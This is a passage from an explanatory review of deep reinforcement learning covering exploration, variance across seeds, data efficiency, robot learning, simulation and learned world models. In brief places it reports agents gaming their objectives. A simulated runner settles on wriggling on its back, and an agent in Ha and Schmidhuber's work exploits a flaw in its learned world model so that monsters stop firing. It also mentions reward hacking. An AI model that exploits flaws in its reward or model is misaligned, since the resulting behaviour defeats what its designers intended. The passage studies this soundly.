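A learned value function, called a critic in this role, can reduce the noise by letting the algorithm credit an action with the change in expected return that followed it instead of with the final result. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a critic, with GRPO, which has no critic and compares several attempts at the same problem. PPO generally did better with small batches. With large batches, GRPO usually overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic, but it often only matched the versions that relied on it less, and in some of the longer runner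 tasks it never caught up with them. GRPO generally needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks. On the pendulum, it overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at 4 episodes per batch when episodes lasted 5 steps, at 256 when they lasted 25, and at 65,536 when they lasted 200.

The same pattern appeared when a language model was trained to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used about a quarter of the computing time. The comparison favours PPO somewhat, because its critic, unlike the model, had access to the tests used to grade the work.

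A critic also has a drawback, because errors in its estimates point the gradient in the wrong direction, and a larger batch does not correct this. In Wei and colleagues' runner task, the gradient estimates from the version of PPO that relied most on its critic moved further from the true gradient as training went on.

### Finding a reward in the first place

An agent can only assign credit for a reward it has received. Suppose a combination lock takes 20 choices between left and right, and gives a reward only if all 20 are correct. An agent that chooses at random opens it on average once in $2^{20}$ attempts, or about a million, and each additional choice doubles the expected number of attempts. Until the lock opens, every return is zero and so is the simplest policy gradient estimate, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. GRPO has the same problem because it makes no adjustment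 when all the attempts in a group receive the same reward.

Prior knowledge greatly improves the odds. An agent that makes each choice correctly 90% of the time opens the lock in 12% of its attempts. Prior knowledge is also a large part of why reinforcement learning works on pretrained models. Millidge argues that these models have hardly had to explore so far, because pretraining has already given them a huge range of sensible things to try.

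If the lock clicks back to the start after any wrong choice, a methodical agent can open it much faster than one that explores at random. It remembers which choice failed at each position, so it needs at most 20 failures to find the combination. DQN explores by taking a random action one time in ten, which does not lead it back to the furthest point it has reached to try untested choices there. If the lock gives no sign of a mistake until the end, no method can do better than trying the combinations one by one, which takes about half a million attempts on average.

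Theorists have used examples of this kind to prove general limits. In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, an amount of experience at least proportional to $S \times A$, because the best reward may depend on a single action in a single state that the agent has not tried often enough. For the lock that clicks, $S \times A$ is only about 40. For a game in which every possible screen is a separate state, it is far too large for an agent to try every action in every state, so the agent has to generalise from the screens it has seen to similar ones.

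Giving the agent good features does not always solve this problem. Good features describe each state so that the agent can calculate its value with a simple weighted sum. Simon Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that in some environments, even when the features fit the true values with only a small error, the agent needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length. Their proof uses an environment that, like a combination lock, gives no feedback until the end. The features would fit almost equally well wherever the reward was, so they do not help the agent find it. Gellért Weisz and colleagues showed in 2020 that an agent that can consult a simulator may still need exponentially many queries, even when the features fit the best policy's values exactly, if there are very many actions to choose from.

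These theorems show that good features alone don't guarantee fast learning without further assumptions about the environment. But each proof shows only that every algorithm is slow on at least one environment in a specially built family, not how common such environments are. Game designers usually scatter rewards along the way to keep players interested. Agents can learn many Atari games from two hours of play, so those games are not combination locks, where only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward. Private Eye is closer to a combination lock, and EfficientZero V2 scores barely above random play on it.

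Exploration also often fails because an agent finds a little reward and settles for it. Irpan guesses that this is how the simulated runner learned to travel on its back. Falling forward earned more than standing still, so the agent learned to fall forward. A strong push then turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more. Once it was flipping reliably, wriggling along on its back was an easier next step than learning to stand up and run. In another of Irpan's examples, a robot arm's initial weights happened to produce violent movements. The arm began to spin at full speed, and would have needed several unusual actions in a row to stop.

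Irpan considered such failures much more common than reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the reward. Researchers had proposed many ways to make agents more curious, but Irpan knew of none that helped in every environment. In 2026 Millidge still described exploration as "strikingly far from solved".

### Why identical runs turn out differently

In reinforcement learning, the agent produces both its training examples and the answers it is trained to match, so both can change during training, whereas in supervised learning they stay the same.

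Q-learning trains each value estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, so errors can spread from one estimate to another. The target uses the highest estimate among the next actions, which makes this worse. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is then 0.5 on average, and the algorithm passes this overestimate back to the previous state. Correct information also spreads slowly. When an agent first finds a reward at the end of a long sequence, only the value of the last step changes at once, and the value of each earlier step is corrected only after the value of the step that follows it.

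The agent's policy also determines what data it gets, which Irpan suggests is why luck matters so much. An agent that happens on good behaviour early will collect more good examples and improve quickly, while one that doesn't may learn ever more strongly that nothing it tries will work.

Irpan saw the effect on about the easiest control task available, balancing a pendulum upright. The agent observes three numbers and controls one, and the reward rises steadily as the pendulum nears vertical. Irpan trained ten agents with the same code and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the program's random choices. Three of the ten failed to learn the task. Irpan had expected to get the algorithm working in two or three weeks, but it took six, partly because a bug, a bad setting or bad luck could each cause a run to fail.

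Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, ran one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with different random seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test ($p = 0.0016$). Researchers could therefore mistake variation between seeds for an improvement from a new method.

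Scores also depended on the implementation, the network size and the scale of the rewards, as well as the random seed. Three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. PPO scored 2,201 with a small policy network and −1,180 with a larger one, although Henderson and colleagues note that the larger network might have needed other settings. Multiplying every reward by a constant could also make a large difference, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Yet according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used more than five seeds.

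Researchers still report the problem. For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and another standard algorithm, SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, the same proportion as in Irpan's experiment eight years earlier.

The spread is the gap between a run near the bottom (the 5th percentile) and one near the top (the 95th), as a percentage of the possible range of scores. In the supervised learning experiments, the gap was never more than 5%. On 21 control tasks, it averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model, had the smallest gap of the four algorithms compared, at 12%, and its successor TD-MPC2 had 18%.

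Better algorithms have raised scores more than they have reduced the variation between runs. On five Atari games, Tanaka and Mahmood found that even a poor run of Rainbow usually beat a good run of DQN, but the gap between good and poor runs was only slightly smaller for Rainbow (14%) than for DQN (17%). Rescaling the signals inside the network made PPO more consistent but did little for SAC. Tessler had credited reliable training to the use of many parallel copies of the environment. Tanaka and Mahmood did not use many copies, so their results do not contradict Tessler, but they suggest that an agent that must learn from a single stream of experience, as a real robot would, is still unreliable.

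More seeds make comparisons more reliable, but each one requires another training run. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. With only three seeds, it was unclear which method was best. Uncertainty in the results fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and more slowly after that. On two tasks, the first three runs gave similar results by chance, which made the estimate look more precise than it was, and the next 17 runs contradicted it.

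The random seed can affect the result more than the choice of reward does. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with one for faithful reasoning, using three runs of each. In the three accuracy runs, the effect under study was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so a single run could have shown even the wrong direction.

Training varies less when the agent does not collect its own data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) tested four algorithms that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded experience. The variance of their success rates across seeds averaged between 0.001 and 0.006, a typical difference of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. This fits Irpan's explanation, since an unlucky start cannot spoil data already recorded. The evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks and algorithms differed from those in the studies that found large variation.

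## Reusing data, learning from demonstrations and training in simulators

An agent whose rewards carry little information can still learn from less real-world experience. It can train more on each step, start from previously recorded behaviour, or practise in a simulator, where experience is easy to generate. None of these methods requires a learned world model, and the most capable robots combine several of them.

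### Training more on each step

DQN already reuses data by training on samples from a replay buffer, its store of past steps. The replay ratio is the number of training updates an agent makes per step in the environment, and DQN's is 0.25. Raising the ratio takes more computation but no extra experience. But a network that trains too often on the same data tends to overfit to its early experience. Schwarzer and colleagues could give BBF a ratio of 8 because they also reset part of the network's weights at regular intervals.

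At that ratio, BBF makes 800,000 updates during its two hours of play, while DQN made 12.5 million during its 200 million frames. BBF therefore reached about the same level with 500 times less experience but only 16 times fewer updates, and each update takes more computation because BBF's network is larger. One run takes about 10 hours on half of a high-end graphics processor, roughly five times as long as the play. Using more computation to reduce practice is worthwhile for a robot, because practice wears out its hardware and needs supervision.

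The gains shrink as the ratio rises. BBF's interquartile mean was 0.84 at a ratio of 2 in Feigenbaum and colleagues' runs and 1.05 at a ratio of 8 in Schwarzer and colleagues', so four times as many updates raised the score by about a quarter. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports a similar pattern for another agent, whose data efficiency improved more when the amount of replay rose from 3 to 6 than when it rose from 6 to 10.

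### What each part of BBF contributes

Schwarzer and colleagues built BBF from SR-SPR, which adds periodic resets to SPR and had an interquartile mean of 0.63. To find out which changes mattered, they removed or altered the parts one at a time and retrained the agent. The table lists the main parts, with all but the last row in the order of importance given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*.

| Part | Setting in BBF | Effect |
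|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 15 layers, each four times the standard width | Narrower networks score lower; doubling the width again adds little |
| Replay ratio | 8 updates per step | The score rises with the ratio |
| Resets | Every 40,000 updates, new final layers and a move halfway to random weights in the rest | Important; a gentler reset of the earlier layers does worse |
| Update horizon | Falls from 10 steps to 3 after each reset | Much better than a fixed 3 or a fixed 10 |
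| Weight decay | Steady pull of the weights towards zero | Clear gain, larger at higher replay ratios |
| Self-prediction | Extra training to predict the network's own later representations | Score drops substantially without it |
| Discount factor | Rises from 0.97 to 0.997 after each reset | Better than a fixed value |
| No noisy layers | Omits the random noise that Rainbow adds to its weights | No significant effect on the score, but large savings in computation |
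| Target network | A slowly changing copy of the weights | Critical once the network is large |

The update horizon is the number $n$ of real rewards that the agent counts before it relies on an estimate. The target for an action becomes

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

With $n = 10$, a single update can carry information about a reward back ten steps instead of one, so learning is fast. But the replay buffer holds steps from older and worse versions of the policy, so values estimated over a long horizon partly reflect how well those versions played. BBF shortens the horizon during training, which makes learning fast at first and the values more accurate later.

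Self-prediction gives the network something to learn at every step, even when no reward arrives. The network turns each screen into a list of numbers and learns to predict the numbers for later screens. BBF doesn't use these predictions to plan or to generate simulated experience, so it still counts as model-free. EfficientZero does plan with a learned model, but its training objective is almost identical, so the two agents that first reached the human level on Atari 100k both use self-prediction.

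The effect of each part depends on the others. SR-SPR's score collapses when its network grows, so a larger network helps only alongside the other changes. Feigenbaum and colleagues' higher-scoring combination of five BBF copies has no target network because averaging the copies already stabilizes the targets. The ablations therefore measure how much a part contributes within BBF, and it may contribute less in another agent.

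### Learning from recorded behaviour

An agent can also avoid much of the early trial and error through imitation learning, in which a network trains on a demonstrator's recorded actions. These provide a right answer at every step instead of an occasional reward. Imitation alone rarely produces a policy better than the demonstrator's, and a small mistake can take the agent into situations that no demonstration covers. Developers therefore often train a policy by imitation until it succeeds some of the time, then improve it with reinforcement learning. In the combination-lock example, imitation would produce the agent that already makes 90% of its choices correctly.

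The goal of offline reinforcement learning is to use only a fixed set of data to find a better policy than the one that produced the data. It suits areas such as healthcare, where trying out actions can be dangerous. The obvious method, running Q-learning on the recorded steps, tends to overrate actions missing from the data.

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions in some state, each with a true value of 5. Only one of them appears in the data, so the agent's estimate for that action is accurate, but the network has to estimate the other nine without data. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of those nine estimates will be about 8 on average. Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimate, so the agent prefers an action that isn't in the data and overestimates its value by about 3. As in ordinary Q-learning, the overestimate then spreads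 to earlier states.

If an agent overestimates an action's value, it can normally try the action, receive less reward than it expected and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't make this correction because it learns only from recorded data. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem extrapolation error and name distribution shift as a related one. A policy that differs from the one that produced the data reaches states that the data cover poorly, where its estimates are less reliable.

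The usual remedy is to keep the agent close to its data, for example by lowering the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Another is to train a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, to imitate the recorded behaviour, and then steer it towards high returns. Staying close to the data also limits how far the agent can improve on it. Developers often combine recorded data with live practice because a moderate amount of new experience can remove much of the difficulty.

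### A few hours on a real robot

The HIL-SERL system learns this way on real robot arms. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) start each task by collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. They use these examples to train a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The classifier's output serves as the reward, so nobody has to write a detailed reward formula. An operator then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.

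During training, the robot acts on its own while the operator watches and takes over when it gets stuck. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations, and half of each training batch comes from this human data. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates the value of the states it reached before the operator took over.

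Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt with two arms took 6 hours. The final policies succeeded in every test trial. Imitation with the same amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%, with 29% at inserting a memory card and 2% at fitting the timing belt. The robots averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt after reinforcement learning, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation. This is strong evidence that deep reinforcement learning no longer needs months of robot time for every new skill.

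Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, reduced the training time further. On five real tasks, their robot first reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes. It makes ten movements a second, so that is about 11,000 to 38,000 steps, well below the Atari 100k allowance. Their method also addresses the overrating of untried actions, by learning a region around the actions that people took. Inside it, the robot can look for better actions freely. Outside it, the estimated value of an action $a$ is

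$$Q(s,a) = B(s) - c - \lVert a - a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $a_{\text{ref}}$ is an action learned from successful human experience, $B(s)$ is its estimated value, and $c$ is the small penalty for each time step. An action outside the region can never appear better than $a_{\text{ref}}$, and its penalty grows with its distance from $a_{\text{ref}}$.

Both systems save robot time by using the time of a person, who has to supervise the training of each policy. Each policy learns one task in one work area. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) also criticises systems of this kind for learning the whole task by reinforcement learning instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly handling changes in the camera images.

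### Practice in simulation

A simulator almost entirely removes the limit on how much experience an agent can collect. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift by running 100 simulated drones in parallel, which produced 100 million steps in 50 minutes on a single workstation. They used PPO, which discards each batch of experience after a few updates, but this waste hardly matters when new experience can be collected so quickly.

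A simulator never matches reality exactly. Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describe the mismatch as a difference between two functions that take the same state and action but give different next states, one for the simulator and one for the real world. A policy can come to depend on details that are true only in the simulator, and then fail on a real machine.

Domain randomisation is the most common remedy. Engineers vary the simulator's settings $e$, such as mass and friction, and train one policy to do well on average across all of them:

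$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim p(e)}\big[G(\pi, e)\big]$$

$G(\pi, e)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under settings $e$, and $p(e)$ is the range of settings the engineers choose. If the range includes settings close to reality, the policy has a good chance of working in the real world. *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), gives the ranges for LATENT, a tennis-playing humanoid. The ball kept between 0.71 and 0.79 of its speed when it bounced, and the air resistance coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.04.

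A policy that must suit every setting may become too cautious for any particular one. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a two-stage way to train a robot to adapt to its setting. Engineers first train a teacher policy using information available only in the simulator, such as friction and the shape of the ground. They then train a student policy to imitate the teacher using only past readings from the robot's own sensors. If the robot's feet have been slipping, for example, the student can respond as the teacher would on a slippery floor.

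Kaufmann and colleagues corrected their simulator instead of randomising its physics. They flew the first version of Swift on the real track for about 50 seconds, measured how its movements and sensor readings differed from the simulation, and added those differences to the simulator. They then trained Swift for another 20 million simulated steps to produce the final policy. In simulated tests with more realistic conditions, Swift always finished a lap, while a policy trained with domain randomisation never did. Swift had the advantage of real flight data, but when Kaufmann and colleagues gave the other methods the same data on sensor noise, those methods improved and still could not complete the track reliably.

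Swift then raced three human champions who had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest race was half a second quicker than any human's. But unlike the human pilots, it had not learned to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could make it fail.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Simulation has worked especially well for whole-body movement. Lee's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) describes how Figure collected years of simulated walking in a few hours in 2025 and transferred the resulting policy to a real humanoid without changes. In Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026), Skild AI reports training a soccer-playing system first with drills based on human movement, then through more than 140 years of simulated games against itself. The system then played on real robots.

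Humanoids also played racket sports at a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026. LATENT kept up three tennis rallies with a person, each of more than 20 exchanges. It had learned from fragments of human tennis movements, which reinforcement learning in simulation then corrected and combined. In table tennis, another robot exchanged 20 shots with the Olympic champion Ding Ning, and two robots had earlier kept up a 77-shot rally with each other, according to the Beijing News report *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026). The head of one team said Ding had been trying to keep the rally going. His team had recorded more than 100 hours of play by coaches and professionals.

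The table tennis robots also relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table to see the ball, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). The rallies show great progress in controlling a body at speed, but provide little evidence about whether a robot could play using its own cameras.

Reinforcement learning has also improved robots that do chores. Many of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes developers using reinforcement learning on experience from deployed robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. On the hardest task, the robots got more than twice as much done in the same time and failed about half as often. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports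 that reinforcement learning with feedback from a learned world model raised a robot's average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. Both systems had first learned by imitation.

### Whether the cost has only moved

In *Towards Deployable RL*, Mannor and Tamar (2023) argued that researchers were working on the wrong problem. Most papers tried to reduce the number of steps needed on a benchmark, using methods so specialised that the best ones for Atari and for simulated robots had little in common. In practice, they wrote, computation can be cheap compared with engineers' time, and demonstrations can make learning much faster. Much of the work is deciding what the agent should observe, which actions it can take and what to reward, but in a benchmark these choices have already been made. Mannor and Tamar concluded that reinforcement learning was uneconomical to deploy, and proposed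 that researchers work on problems whose solutions would be valuable in themselves.

HIL-SERL supports much of this argument. Its developers chose and cropped the camera views, described the arm's position relative to where it started, built a controller that kept random movements safe, and trained a separate network to open and close the gripper. None of this work would improve scores on a benchmark such as Atari. But they also chose their learning algorithm because it needed little data. Without such an algorithm, a few hours of practice would not have been enough. Benchmark research produced a necessary part of the system, though a much smaller one than its share of the literature would suggest.

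A related objection is that a simulator saves training time on the robot but takes engineers time to build. Kaufmann and colleagues modelled Swift's propellers, battery and motor controller, including quirks of the controller's software, and fitted the aerodynamic model to data from flights on the race track itself. The 50 seconds of flight used for the final correction were therefore only part of the real-world data used to develop Swift. Domain randomisation still requires engineers to decide which quantities to vary and by how much.

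Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on the task. Huxiu's article asks whether equations, data or computation can handle each part of the problem most easily. A robot doesn't need to learn gravity through training, because the equations are easy to write down. But nobody can easily specify how a humanoid with 29 joints should hit a forehand, so it makes sense to let it learn by trial and error in simulation, even if it falls over millions of times.

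The engineering may also take less work. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses a project in which AI coding agents set up simulations and write the reward functions. O'Shei argues that this replaces a shortage of data with the problem of testing policies and transferring them to real robots, since a policy may learn to exploit simulator assumptions that are false for real motors and sensors. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes another approach, which turns real scenes into simulations that engineers can vary and reuse.

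In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Kyle Vedder predicted that robotics would follow the path of language models, with imitation on a huge scale followed by reinforcement learning. Vedder argues that imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and that people cannot keep correcting them by hand on every new task. Vedder expects reinforcement learning to make robots reliable by training them in conventional physics simulators built to match real settings. As evidence that large-scale pretraining has begun to work for robots, Vedder cites GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without training on those tasks.

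Recent results support the prediction that imitation will come first and reinforcement learning second. The evidence for conventional simulators is more mixed. They have produced the best results in walking, racing and sport, where the main physics is fairly well understood. But the laundry and espresso robots improved through real-world experience, and Lee reports that training in simulation works less well for many tasks other than walking. HIL-SERL, which trained on hardware, learned several skills that would be hard to simulate accurately, such as threading a flexible belt and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. For tasks like these, a few hours of supervised practice may take less work than building a good enough simulator.

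## Learning a model of the environment

Researchers have long proposed learned world models as a remedy for both data inefficiency and inflexibility. An agent that can predict the results of its actions can practise without acting in the real environment, and in principle it can use the same predictions to pursue a new goal. World models have clearly reduced how much real experience some agents need, but the evidence that agents can reuse them for new goals is weaker.

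The term "world model" has several meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict actions along with observations. In reinforcement learning, it usually means an approximation of the environment's function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action.

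### What a perfect model makes possible

Some of the clearest evidence that models help comes from agents that have a perfect model. In the Atari comparison that Irpan called unfair, the search algorithm beat DQN because it could try out moves in the emulator before making them. Irpan also cites Yuval Tassa and colleagues, who controlled simulated robots in 2012 with model predictive control. This method uses the physics simulator to work out a short sequence of good actions, carries out the first, and then plans again. It needed no training and ran in nearly real time on the hardware of the time. Irpan thought the robots' movements compared well with those of DeepMind's 2017 parkour agents, which had trained on 64 parallel workers for more than 100 hours.

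Most real tasks have no perfect simulator, so the agent has to learn its model from experience. In 2018, this seemed to Irpan to work sometimes when the state was a short list of numbers, such as joint angles, but to be usually too hard with images.

### The Dyna loop

Richard Sutton described the basic method, called Dyna, in 1990. A Dyna agent repeats four steps:

1. It acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
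2. It trains its model on the stored experience.
3. It generates imagined experience by running its policy in the model.
4. It improves its policy or value estimates using the imagined experience. In Sutton's version, it learns from the real experience too.

Suppose an agent in a maze finds a reward after ten moves. With ordinary Q-learning, it would have to walk the route many times to correct the values of the early moves. An agent that has learned a model of the maze can instead simulate those moves repeatedly and correct all ten values before it takes another real step.

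A replay buffer can do some of this too, but it contains only the actions the agent took. A model can also predict what would have followed from other actions. This advantage depends on predicting several steps in a row. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that Dyna with one-step predictions is no better than model-free learning with a replay buffer.

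### Searching with a learned model

Modern agents use learned models in two main ways. One is to search through possible futures before each action, as a chess program does. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, does this without knowing the rules of the game. It has three learned parts:

- A representation network turns recent screens into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
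- A prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value and how promising each action is.

The search builds a tree of imagined futures from the current hidden state. At each point in the tree, it follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after action $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the prediction network's initial probability for it. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action, $N(s)$ is the total count for all actions, and $c$ is nearly constant. Suppose the search has tried left eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and right once, with a value of 0.5. If the initial probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and $c$ is 1.25, left scores 0.89 and right scores 1.06. The search tries right next because it has tried right less often.

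When the search reaches a new hidden state, the prediction network estimates that state's value, and the algorithm uses the estimate to update the value of every action on the path. On Atari, MuZero does this 50 times before each move and then favours the action it has tried most. The search usually chooses better than the prediction network alone, so MuZero trains the network to match the search's choices. It trains the reward and value predictions on the real rewards that follow.

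MuZero's hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and action, so it doesn't need enough information to redraw the screen. The model can ignore scenery, but it has little to learn from when rewards are rare. EfficientZero therefore adds the kind of self-prediction that BBF uses, by training the dynamics network to match the hidden state that the representation network computes from the real next screen.

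### Training a policy in imagination

The other approach is to use the model as a practice environment and then act without any search. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, the best-known agent of this kind, and *Nature* published the work in 2025. Three parts of its model handle the passage of time:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

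The sequence model $f$ keeps a running summary $h_t$ of what has happened. The encoder $q$ combines that summary with the current screen $x_t$ to produce a compact code $z_t$. The dynamics predictor $p$ predicts the code from the summary alone, and training brings the predicted code and the encoder's code closer together. Other networks, called heads, predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the screen so that the code keeps enough detail.

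An imagined rollout begins from a stored moment of real play. At each step, the policy picks an action and the sequence model updates the summary. The dynamics predictor then supplies the next code in place of the encoder, and the reward head predicts the reward. The rollout stops after 16 steps, and a critic estimates the return that would have followed. DreamerV3 then makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the critic predicted. The agent learns from the imagined codes without drawing the screens.

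Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals mattered by preventing some of them from shaping the codes. Performance depended mostly on reconstructing the inputs and much less on predicting rewards and values. This is consistent with rewards carrying little information, whereas the model can learn something from every screen.

With a single set of settings, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and three-dimensional mazes. It beat a well-tuned version of PPO in every group of tasks. On the mazes and similar three-dimensional tasks, it needed 100 million frames to outperform agents that had trained for a billion steps, although those agents were not designed for data efficiency. These results are good evidence against the complaint that engineers must retune the algorithm for every task, but DreamerV3 still trains a separate network for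 each one.

Its data efficiency on Atari 100k is less impressive. Its median score is less than half EfficientZero's, although Hafner and colleagues say the two are hard to compare because EfficientZero resets levels early. The model-free BBF also scored higher. The agent in *M3* (Cohen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reached a human-level median without search. It earns extra imagined reward for reaching situations where four copies of its prediction head disagree, which leads it to collect the data its model most needs.

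### Minecraft and Craftax

DreamerV3's most famous result is in Minecraft, where a player must obtain a series of 12 items, ending with a diamond, in a new random world each time. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, with no human demonstrations. At 20 steps a second, that is about 1,400 hours of play, while experienced people need about 20 minutes to get a diamond. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses actions at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.

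Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds without playing the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained the agent in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The model first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood. Finally, the agent improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside the model, which no longer changed.

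Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's VPT agent, which had imitated 270,000 hours of online video, mostly got no further than making sticks. Dreamer 4 did better with about a hundredth of the data. A policy built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, is a stronger comparison. It imitated the same recordings as Dreamer 4 and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Practice in Dreamer 4's learned model of the environment also helped more with the harder items.

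Dreamer 4's achievement is learning from recordings, which would be valuable for robots that cannot safely practise. It used 2,541 hours of experience, nearly twice as much as DreamerV3. The recordings also came from people who knew how to play, and a fixed list of prompts specified which item the agent should pursue next. However, Dreamer 4 had to use a mouse and keyboard, including for crafting, which is harder than using DreamerV3's controls.

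One finding suggests that such models could eventually learn from ordinary video. Including the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video gave most of the improvement in prediction accuracy that including them for all the hours would have given. The model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game where it was trained on video without actions.

Agents have also been tested with much less training experience on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The reward is essentially the percentage of 22 achievements that a player unlocks in an episode. Dedieu and colleagues' agent reached 69.66% after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human experts. The human figure comes from five people playing Crafter, a nearly identical game, and has a margin of about 10 points, so the agent roughly matched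 them.

Human experts were also much better at the rare achievements. An earlier version of the agent earned an average of 67.42% of the possible reward, but on a measure that gives more weight to rarely unlocked achievements, it scored 27.9% and the experts scored 50.5%. On the full version of Craftax, which has more levels, it earned only 5.44% of the possible reward.

Dedieu and colleagues also found that a world model can make an agent worse. Their first model-based agent scored 31.93%, far below the 55.49% of a good model-free agent. To improve it, they used Sutton's idea of training the policy on both real and imagined experience, which DreamerV3 and many similar agents don't do. They also waited for 200,000 real steps before using the model, and gave it a simpler way to encode images. The final agent scored 67.42%, but only 55.02% when its policy wasn't trained on real experience,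 and 33.54% without the waiting period. Training took about 50 times as long as it did for the model-free agent.

### How small errors become large ones

In an imagined rollout, each prediction becomes the input to the next, so mistakes accumulate. Suppose the model predicts the wrong next state with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. After $t$ steps, the rollout has gone wrong with probability at most $t\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward at step $t$ can therefore be off by up to $t\varepsilon$, and the return over $H$ steps by up to

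$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the return estimated from a 16-step rollout can be off by at most 1.36 out of 16. Over 100 steps, the error can reach 50.5 out of 100, which makes the estimate nearly useless in the worst case. This is why DreamerV3 simulates only 16 steps at a time and Dedieu and colleagues' agent only 20, with each rollout starting from a real situation.

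Dedieu and colleagues measured the effect by giving three of their models the same 20-step sequences of actions. Accuracy fell as the sequences went on. Some mistakes were harmless, such as predicting a monster that could have appeared but didn't. Others broke the rules of the game. The weakest model added wood that the player had not collected and let the player place a plant without a sapling.

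Training a policy in the model makes such mistakes more harmful, because it rewards any behaviour that the model overrates. If an action wrongly produced free wood in the model, the policy would learn to repeat it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this in 2018 in a shooting game where the player dodges fireballs. Their agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing in its model, but this did not work in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random helped, because the agent could no longer rely on a particular mistake.

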